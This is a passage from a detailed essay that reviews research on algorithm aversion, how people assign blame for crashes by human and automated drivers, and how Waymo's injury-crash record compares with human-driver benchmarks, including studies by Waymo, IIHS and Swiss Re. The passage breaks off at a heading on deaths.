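Several later experiments found little or no aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, telling some that economists had written them and others that chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favor the economists. Antoniou also cites an experiment by Germann and Merkle in which people choosing between a human and an algorithm to manage their investments cared mainly about returns. Neither experiment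 repeats the 2015 design, so they limit how widely its result applies but do not overturn it.

Antoniou's model also distinguishes two sources of aversion. Some people believe that algorithms are less able than humans, while others dislike using them even when they are equally able. Better information should reduce the first kind of aversion but not the second, so a regulator who publishes crash rates can expect to persuade only some sceptics.

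Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that the average preference for humans is small and varies a great deal. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If the judgements follow a bell curve, a random person judging an AI would be less favourable than a random person judging a human about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. Zehnle and her co-authors add that the resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

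*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six co-authors, tries to explain the variation. They argue that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans and that the task does not call for treating someone as an individual. The pattern across more than 160 studies fits this, according to MIT Sloan, Lu's business school. People tend to favour AI for forecasting sales or dating a painting. Patients often want a doctor to treat them as individuals, but passengers rarely need this from a car. If the theory is right, acceptance of driverless cars should depend mostly on whether people believe that the cars drive better than humans.

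### Language models and growing familiarity

Hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots since 2022 and have kept using them despite their mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how much people rely on such systems. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and then revised their answers. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

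When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they could not tell the two apart, and the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors, which is close to the reverse of algorithm aversion and arguably more dangerous.

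In the last experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This difference doesn't measure trust alone, because the human advisers were other participants and the models may have argued better. A mixed record, compared with an accurate one, reduced the models' influence more than the humans'. The asymmetry that Dietvorst and his co-authors found may therefore hold even where people rely on the machine more overall.

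*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly people react to errors by a tool that draws diagrams. The 577 American participants saw ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if its diagram was successful. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. Between the groups that saw the fewest and the most failures, the success rate fell by 44%, from nine in ten to five in ten, but bids fell by only 22%, so if anything, people underreacted to the errors. They did not bid significantly less when the tool had failed on simple diagrams instead of complicated ones, although failures on simple diagrams are less typical of humans. The study did not include a human comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have been more forgiving of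 a person.

Familiarity may help to explain the change. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college that had tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm, which then failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. They told some participants that colleges had conventionally used people for this job, and others that they had used algorithms. Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were, from 1 to 6:

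| Usual decision-maker | Algorithm's errors | Officer's errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

Making algorithms the norm narrowed the gap by more than half, mostly because people became harsher on the officer. Participants' recommendations for the future even turned against human decision-makers who had made errors. This is only partly bias towards the familiar, because the description of the usual method included ten years of use, which is some evidence that it works.

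Together, these results make it likely that people are less averse to chatbots now than they were to statistical models in 2015. They do not measure a trend, however, because the studies differ in their tasks, machines and human alternatives, and chatbots are persuasive in a way that a column of forecasts is not. Growing trust in chatbots also may not extend to cars.

### From forecasting errors to physical harm

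The 2015 finding probably applies to driving in at least one respect. Like the participants who saw only the model's errors, people hear about individual driverless car crashes in the news but rarely about the human crashes in the same city that week. Publishing the human record alongside the machine's would correct this imbalance, but it may not fully restore trust, since seeing both records did not do so for the participants who were shown them.

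It can also be reasonable to lose more confidence in a machine than in humans after a mistake if the machine is new. Suppose human drivers have had 400 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and a new driverless car has had one in 500,000 miles. One more human crash raises the estimated human rate by 0.25%, whereas one more crash by the car at about the same mileage doubles its estimated rate, from half the human rate to about the human rate. The car's crash therefore justifies a stronger reaction. This justification weakens as the car's mileage grows, because each crash then changes the estimate less.

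Diminishing sensitivity applies less well to driving. Nearly every trip ends without a crash, whoever is driving, so a human driver offers hardly any extra chance of a perfect result. People may still imagine that a person would have handled a particular emergency perfectly. Acting on that belief would do more harm on the road than in a forecasting game, where missing by 8 instead of 4 loses a few cents. Stopping four metres later can turn a near miss into a death, so a driver who is usually perfect but occasionally terrible is a bad choice.

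The remedy of giving people a little control is also harder to apply in a car. Adjusting a forecast by a few percentiles does little damage, but a passenger who can adjust the steering may cause a crash. Designers could offer choices that do not affect safety, such as the route or where to stop. It is unclear whether these would satisfy the same wish for control, since the forecasting participants were adjusting the forecast itself.

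Finally, a bad forecast in these experiments harmed only the person who had chosen the forecaster. A self-driving car also endangers people outside it, and its designers have to decide, for example, how long it should hold up traffic behind a cyclist before overtaking. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers are less tolerant of a company using an algorithm when they feel the decision involves a moral trade-off. Evidence that the algorithm is more accurate does not answer that objection, which is about who should make the decision.

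## Experiments on blame after a crash

Participants who bet on the wrong forecaster lost a few dollars at most, but psychologists have also studied how people react when a machine's mistake kills someone. They usually ask people to read a short account of a crash and rate how much the driver is to blame. A *blame asymmetry* is a difference in how much people blame a machine and a person for the same error and harm. Researchers have found asymmetries in both directions, largely because some described the person and the machine in the same car and others described them in different cars.

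### Two drivers in one car

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with two drivers, each of which can be a person or a machine. The primary driver operates the car, and the secondary driver watches and intervenes if the primary driver makes a mistake. A car with a machine as its primary driver resembles a Tesla on Autopilot, which a person has to supervise. When the machine is the secondary driver, the car resembles one with Toyota's Guardian system, which overrides the human driver in an emergency.

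In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online each read about one pairing of drivers and two crashes, both of which killed a pedestrian. In one crash, the primary driver correctly stayed on course, but the secondary driver intervened and steered into the pedestrian. Only the secondary driver made an error. In the other, the primary driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve, so both made an error. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them:

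| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Only secondary errs: primary's blame | Only secondary errs: secondary's blame | Both err: primary's blame | Both err: secondary's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21 | 84 | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 16 | 87 | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

When only the secondary driver made an error, readers blamed that driver heavily, and about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers made an error, readers blamed the person more than the machine, by 24 points if the person was driving and 16 if the person was supervising.

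This gap arises mostly because participants were lenient towards the machine. A machine scored about 68 when it shared the car with another machine, but only 53 or 57 for the same failure when it shared the car with a person. A person's score was much the same whether the other driver was a person or a machine. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the leniency.

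Some later accounts misreport this result. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, writes that participants blamed the machine more in both types of crash, but says in the next sentence that they blamed the human more. The data support only the second statement, and only for crashes in which both drivers made an error.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Awad and Levine (2020) add two studies in which the crash report looked like a newspaper article. When both drivers made an error, readers blamed the person more. The estimated gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 points among 375 online participants who read the newspaper version, and 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same version. In another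 study, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The preprint reported no significant gap in that study, while the published version, which excludes participants who were asked about the car's programmer, reports a gap of 3.6 points.

Awad and his co-authors worry that juries will excuse manufacturers when a supervised car crashes, and that manufacturers will then feel too little pressure to improve their designs. They compare this to the years before the 1960s, when people blamed drivers for crashes, and manufacturers had little reason to protect occupants until federal rules required it. The comparison is apt, but a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 in the most representative sample is weak evidence about what juries will do.

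The ratings also suggest a perverse incentive for designers of emergency systems. A machine that wrongly overrides a human driver gets a score of 84, while one that fails to correct the driver's mistake gets 53. Kahl points out that manufacturers might therefore make these systems more passive. A system that intervened more often could attract more blame even if it saved more lives overall.

### Supervisors with little chance to react

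If people blame the human supervisor because they overestimate what a supervisor can do, explaining her limitations should reduce the blame. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take these limitations into account in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and prompted its driver to take over immediately. She failed to, and the car crashed. In one version she had been paying full attention. In the others she had been distracted for a short or long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news) or because her mind had wandered to dinner or her holidays.

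Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash. They rated a distracted driver's awareness of the situation 31 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than an attentive driver's. But they held the distracted driver about 10 points more responsible, and how able they thought she was to avoid the crash had no significant effect on how responsible they held her. They also did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, which they rated about 65 and 56 points less responsible than the driver.

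Blaming the driver who chose to read the news is easy to defend, because she made herself unable to respond. The daydreamer's lapse is harder to blame on her alone, because people's minds wander when they supervise a machine that rarely needs them, which makes the lapse partly a predictable result of the car's design. Yet participants held her about as responsible as the driver who was reading. Some of them may have been describing the rules, since the question covered legal responsibility as well as moral blame, and manufacturers' terms of use require drivers to stay alert. But many people cannot do that for long. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because she absorbs the blame for a system over which she has little control.

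Some people hold occupants responsible for a crash even when those occupants are not supposed to drive. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about ambulances whose crews would not have to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 held the crew on board most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. Answers for emergency trips were similar. One participant would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for the system's actions. The sample is small, and firefighters may have a stronger sense of professional duty than taxi passengers, but they are the people who would have to work in such vehicles.

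People also assign some responsibility to ordinary passengers. *Not in Control, but Liable?*, cited by Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, attributes this partly to people expecting occupants to foresee possible harm. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, the user of a fully automated car scored 33 after the car failed to swerve. But the car industry scored 36 when a person driving an ordinary car made the same mistake, so a score in the thirties may reflect little more than some connection with the crash.

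### A person or a machine driving alone

Experiments that compare a crash by a driverless car with the same crash by a human driver are more useful to a regulator deciding whether to license driverless cars. Each participant normally reads about only one kind of driver, so nobody has to divide blame between the two.

Peng Liu and Du coined the term "blame attribution asymmetry" for their finding that people judge the machine more harshly than the person. The car in their experiments was semi-automated, and either the system or its human driver caused the crash, though the experiments are often cited as evidence about driverless cars. Awad and his co-authors found no reliable difference in blame for similar crashes, where only one of the car's two drivers, human or machine, made an error. In one of Liu and Du's experiments, 325 Chinese participants read about a crash that killed a pedestrian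 and rated blame from 1 to 10. Ratings were half a point higher for the machine than for the person.

This half-point may reflect how the researchers described the crash. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the descriptions attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the person's to "inattentiveness". Most drivers have been inattentive at some point, whereas a malfunction suggests that someone sold a defective product. Participants also rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together in one version but only the driver in the other.

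Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, removed the first of these problems. They told 259 Chinese participants about a supermarket's vehicle, driven either by a person or entirely by a machine. When a car suddenly changed lanes, the vehicle swerved to avoid it, went out of control and killed a pedestrian on the pavement. This time the machine and its manufacturer scored 1.5 points more than the person. Language models showed the asymmetry too. GPT-4, which was current when the experiment ran in 2023, gave the machine about three points more than the person.

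These results look less consistent when set beside those of Awad and his co-authors, whose second study included 397 people who read about either an ordinary car or a fully automated one:

| Crash | Person's blame | Machine's blame | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared car, secondary driver steers into pedestrian (Awad and colleagues) | 87 | 84 | 100-point |
| Sole driver fails to swerve (Awad and colleagues) | 76 | 76 | 100-point |
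| Shared car, one party causes a pedestrian's death (Liu and Du) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1 to 10 |
| Sole driver swerves to avoid another car (Chu and colleagues) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1 to 10 |

One possible explanation is that readers excuse people more readily than machines when a crash was hard to avoid. In the experiments by Awad and his co-authors, the driver made a clear mistake, and readers blamed both people and machines heavily. In the supermarket crash, another driver created the danger, and readers were lenient only towards the person.

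Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, provide some support for this. They varied how difficult the situation was in stories where a person or a self-driving car crashed. In their second study, 317 people read five stories each, and blame averaged 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unusual ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines more than people in the unusual and complex situations, but the result for simple situations was inconclusive. The difference was significant in only two of the five stories. In an earlier study, 198 participants blamed machines more in simple situations too.

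The average differences are modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the supermarket crash involving the machine would assign more blame than a random reader of the version involving a person about 66% of the time. For the semi-automated car, the figure is about 58%. Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences can still matter, because journalists may share them and people tend to adopt the majority view. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, also report a bias against self-driving vehicles among 967 trial judges.

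### Blame, severity and compensation

In the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, Liu and Du found that participants who read about a crash assigned more blame and responsibility to the automated system and its manufacturer than to a human driver. Participants also judged the automated system's crash to be more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. These results held whether the crash injured or killed the victim.

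The severity ratings are the hardest to justify if severity means the harm done, because a pedestrian's death is the same harm whether a machine or a person causes it. But participants may have understood the word more broadly and, as with Three Mile Island, treated the crash as a warning, in this case about every other car that runs the same software.

If compensation is meant to make up for the victim's loss, equal injuries call for equal payments. A larger payment makes more sense as a way to deter a manufacturer, or because a company can afford it. Liu and Du suggest that policymakers might need to consider that the public wants victims of automated cars to receive more than usual. A regulator could respond to this preference through insurance or liability rules without changing how safe the car must be. None of the three ratings measures how much safer than human drivers the car would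 have to be before participants allowed it on the road.

### Why people might blame a machine more

One proposed explanation is that people expect more of machines, so a crash is a greater disappointment. The evidence is mixed. In a study by Franklin and colleagues, participants who read about machines said they had expected a mistake slightly more than those who read about people. This counts against the explanation, but not decisively, because participants answered after reading five accounts of crashes. People who trusted self-driving cars more did blame them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

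Zhang and colleagues found that expectations affect blame when they concern a particular skill. They showed 206 British participants six traffic incidents, each with three outcomes ranging from a near miss to injury. They told half that an experienced person was driving, and half that the driver was an advanced computer system with "an impeccable safety record". Participants blamed the machine more in five incidents, but blamed the person much more in the sixth, which involved a bus. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced this reversal to the extent to which a human driver could have foreseen the crash. People apparently think humans are better than machines at anticipating trouble, and blame them more when they fail to anticipate it.

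Psychologists have long linked blame to thoughts about what someone could have done differently. In the bus incident, readers seem to have judged each driver by what that driver could have done. They were harder on the person than on the machine. If they had judged the machine by what a person would have done in its place, they should have been especially hard on it, because human foresight would have helped most in that incident. This result seems to conflict with the idea that people blame a machine because they can easily imagine a person avoiding the crash. However, the experiments did not directly measure how easily readers imagined a better driver, so the idea still needs a proper test.

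A third explanation concerns intention. César Hidalgo and his co-authors gave Americans accounts of accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree that forced a car to swerve. Chu and colleagues report that participants judged a driverless car's action to be more intentional, more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's. Although the car has no wish to hurt anyone, its swerve is in a sense more deliberate, because engineers can decide in advance how it should respond to an obstacle, whereas a startled driver reacts on reflex. The finding shows that judgements of intention and blame go together, but not that one causes the other. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's actions as less intentional than a human driver's but still more harmful and more wrong, though a language model may reach its answers differently from people.

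Liu and Du favoured a fourth explanation, that crashes by machines provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase blame. Their participants did report feeling worse about the machine's crash. But participants in the supermarket experiment felt equally bad about both crashes and still blamed the machine more, so stronger negative feelings cannot be necessary for the asymmetry.

Finally, people who blame the car may mean the company that made it. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* reports a survey of 396 people, who put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a great deal on manufacturers and the government. Awad and Levine asked some participants about the car and others about its manufacturer, and got similar ratings, which fits this explanation.

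If so, many of these experiments have compared a person with a corporation. The supermarket's human driver also had an employer, which might have trained her badly or given her too tight a schedule, but participants rated only the driver. A fairer test would ask them to rate a taxi company after a crash by its human driver and a driverless-taxi company after the same crash by its car. Any remaining difference would be better evidence of prejudice against machines. Until someone runs that test, at least part of the asymmetry has a reasonable explanation other than prejudice. People have reason to expect more of a company than of a driver who had a second to react, because the company decides whether to put its cars on the road, profits from them and can correct the same fault in all of them.

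## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

A regulator needs to know how often a driverless car crashes compared with human drivers, though people may judge it by a single crash. Serious crashes are rare, so a company has to drive a long way before anyone can reliably compare its record with that of human drivers. Waymo has driven far enough to show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets, but not far enough to show the same for deaths.

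### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. They started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as this would have a probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109 of getting through any one mile without a death, and a probability Rⁿ of getting through *n* miles without one. Suppose the fleet drives so far that this probability falls to 5% and still has not killed anyone. An observer can then be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. The distance follows from setting Rⁿ to 0.05:

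n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death during that driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The same calculation gives much shorter distances for more common harms: 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

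Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than people takes much longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, it can expect about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers, a gap of 11. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by about its square root, 6.6, through luck alone. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be at least 1.645 times this variation, which is also about 11, so 5 billion miles is only just enough. If *h* is the human rate and *c* the car's rate:

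n = c × (1.645 / (h − c))²

Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the test distance required. Even after 5 billion miles, the chance of detecting the improvement would be only 50%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, and that detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion. They conclude that test driving alone cannot prove a car safe before its release.

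Waymo can more easily show that its cars are safer than human drivers if it compares injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, and if the improvement is much larger than 20%.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo (2026) released its latest figures in September. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

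| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected over the same distance from the human benchmark. They had only about three serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction in serious-injury crashes is at least about 85%.

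*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell. Many of the crashes that companies report are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

The results for injury crashes vary by city:

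| City | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury crash rate differs little between cities, but the highest human benchmark is more than three times the lowest. Waymo's cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, yet San Francisco shows a larger reduction because its human benchmark is much higher. The reliability of these reductions therefore depends largely on how Waymo constructs the benchmark.

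### How Waymo constructs the benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with crashes reported to the police and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, matches the human data to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location.

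The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the reported number by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may be wrong for particular cities. But Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in airbag crashes, which it does not correct for underreporting, so the correction cannot account for most of the gap between Waymo and human drivers.

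The adjustment for location can matter more. Crashes are more frequent on dense city streets, where a taxi fleet spends much of its time, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For example, if human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and do 10% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.4. If Waymo does 60% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.4 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2). Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for time of day with the available data. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so Waymo looks worse than it should if its cars do more of their driving at night than people do.

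The human benchmark should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a driverless fleet reports each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash rate instead would make a fleet of average safety look nearly 80% more dangerous than human drivers.

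Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. If one of its cars made another driver swerve into a tree, the crash would not appear in these rates. The comparison also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways, where Waymo suspended service in the summer of 2026.

### The insurance institute's study

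Waymo's employees chose these methods, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the reports that companies had to send NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024.

The 1,692 reports described only 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed several about the same one. The researchers removed 239 incidents that were not on a public road, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving. They also removed two with unusable descriptions, which left 736. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. The answer was "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for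 577. An airbag deployment always counted as "yes", but a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene usually did not.

Waymo was the only company with adequate mileage data. In driverless operation, it had 64 of the "yes" or "maybe" crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and its injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

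The sorting involves judgement, and Teoh and colleagues checked it against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes, a reassuring rise. They infer they may have counted too many crashes as reportable, but their percentages imply that about 180 crashes had some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable. If Waymo's total were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be 64% instead of 68%.

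By city, the reductions were 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate in the paper and 4% higher in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

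### Why the two sets of results differ

Waymo's headline figure of 82% is for crashes with injuries, while the institute's 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the two studies' figures are 82% and 81%.

The two studies agree even though they correct for unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo raises the human count, whereas the institute lowers Waymo's count by removing crashes that people would not have reported. The institute's injury crash rates per million miles are therefore lower for both humans (1.49, compared with 3.77 in Waymo's study) and Waymo (0.28, compared with 0.67). Even a mismatched comparison that takes the number less favourable to Waymo from each study, 0.67 for Waymo and the uncorrected 1.49 for humans, gives Waymo 55% fewer injury crashes.

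The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo was not operating, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use most. The federal mileage figures for San Francisco also jumped in 2024, which the institute's researchers think may be an error. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the region's, the 35% reduction understates Waymo's advantage. The institute's figures show 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that result is based on only five Waymo crashes.

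Both studies rely on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, and crash descriptions can omit injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions by a rule similar to the institute's. The model labelled 7.5% of the crashes with a recorded injury as unreportable because their descriptions didn't mention the injury. The institute's researchers could also consult the recorded injury and airbag data, so they probably missed fewer.

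### Empty cars and extra miles

A driverless taxi has no occupants to injure while it is on its way to pick up a passenger. In the institute's sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars only damaged property, compared with 55% of the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* examines crashes above a minimum severity by all driverless companies. Someone was injured in 66% of such crashes by human-driven cars and 28% of those by driverless cars. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference.

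Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The second point is stronger, because airbag crashes fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did, so empty seats cannot be the main reason for Waymo's low rate.

Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, but empty cars add traffic. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a car drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, its injury crash rate per passenger-carrying mile is 1.34, which is still 64% below the benchmark for someone driving herself. Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before it caused a net increase in injury crashes. That threshold would be lower if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

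### Crashes from behind

About 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in most such crashes another vehicle ran into the driverless car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hits them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The difference could mean that driverless cars are not at fault, or that they brake in ways that surprise people.

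The crash rate per mile is more informative than the mix of crash types. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but Waymo had only 13 such crashes, so the true rates could be about the same.

Waymo's larger dataset suggests that people run into its cars from behind about as often as they run into one another. The human benchmark predicts 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and human drivers would be hit from behind in about half of them, or 85. Waymo's cars had 88 such crashes, and if they were hit from behind in roughly nine-tenths of them, the number is about 78. The same estimate for airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether the car is empty, gives about 30 for Waymo and 28 for human drivers. This is evidence against a large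 extra danger from odd braking, but it does not rule out a smaller one that the cars' caution in other respects might offset.

Insurance claims are another way to examine fault, because claims against a driver depend partly on who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those against human drivers from the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If Waymo's cars often caused the crashes in which others hit them, some of those people would probably have claimed successfully.

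### Changing software

Waymo's total mileage covers several years of software and hardware, although passengers ride only with the current version. Lorenzo Strigini, an engineer quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), notes that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo responds that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes per version to analyse.

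Waymo's older releases give some evidence that safety did not decline as the software changed and the fleet grew. Its early comparison over 7.1 million miles showed 80% fewer injury crashes, and its release covering 170.7 million miles through December 2025 showed 82% fewer. The reduction was still 82% after another 100 million miles, so it must have been about the same over those added miles.

A future update could still introduce the same fault into every car at once. At the mileage of early 2026, Waymo's cars have about ten injury crashes every four weeks, so a doubling of the rate would be noticeable within about a month. Serious-injury crashes happen only about once every five months, so a doubling of those could take a year or two to detect. Because crash statistics reveal the worst harms so slowly, a regulator also needs evidence from before each update. Waymo relies on a safety case,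 a structured argument backed by evidence, which it prepares before release. It does not treat its crash record as proof that its cars are safe enough.

### Newer cars and sober drivers

Because the human average includes older cars, Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. The age of the cars therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

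Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Police records show how many drunk drivers crash, but there are no good data on how many miles people drive drunk in each city, so researchers cannot calculate separate crash rates for drunk and sober drivers. Waymo also says that comparing its cars with all drivers is the right way to measure their effect on current safety. That is reasonable, but a regulator might prefer the stricter comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

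In the hypothetical city described earlier, sober and attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes. If this were true in Waymo's cities, its 82% reduction would shrink to 64% when compared with those drivers. They would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo. This seems unlikely for injuries of all kinds, but which drivers Waymo is compared with matters more for deaths, since Kalra and Paddock report that drunk drivers are involved in 41% of fatal crashes.

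Waymo's cars also do not appear to pose a greater risk than human drivers to people outside the car. The institute counted three reportable crashes with cyclists, which put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, but the confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In Waymo's larger dataset, nine crashes injured cyclists and seven injured pedestrians, compared with predictions of 65 and 93.

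### Deaths

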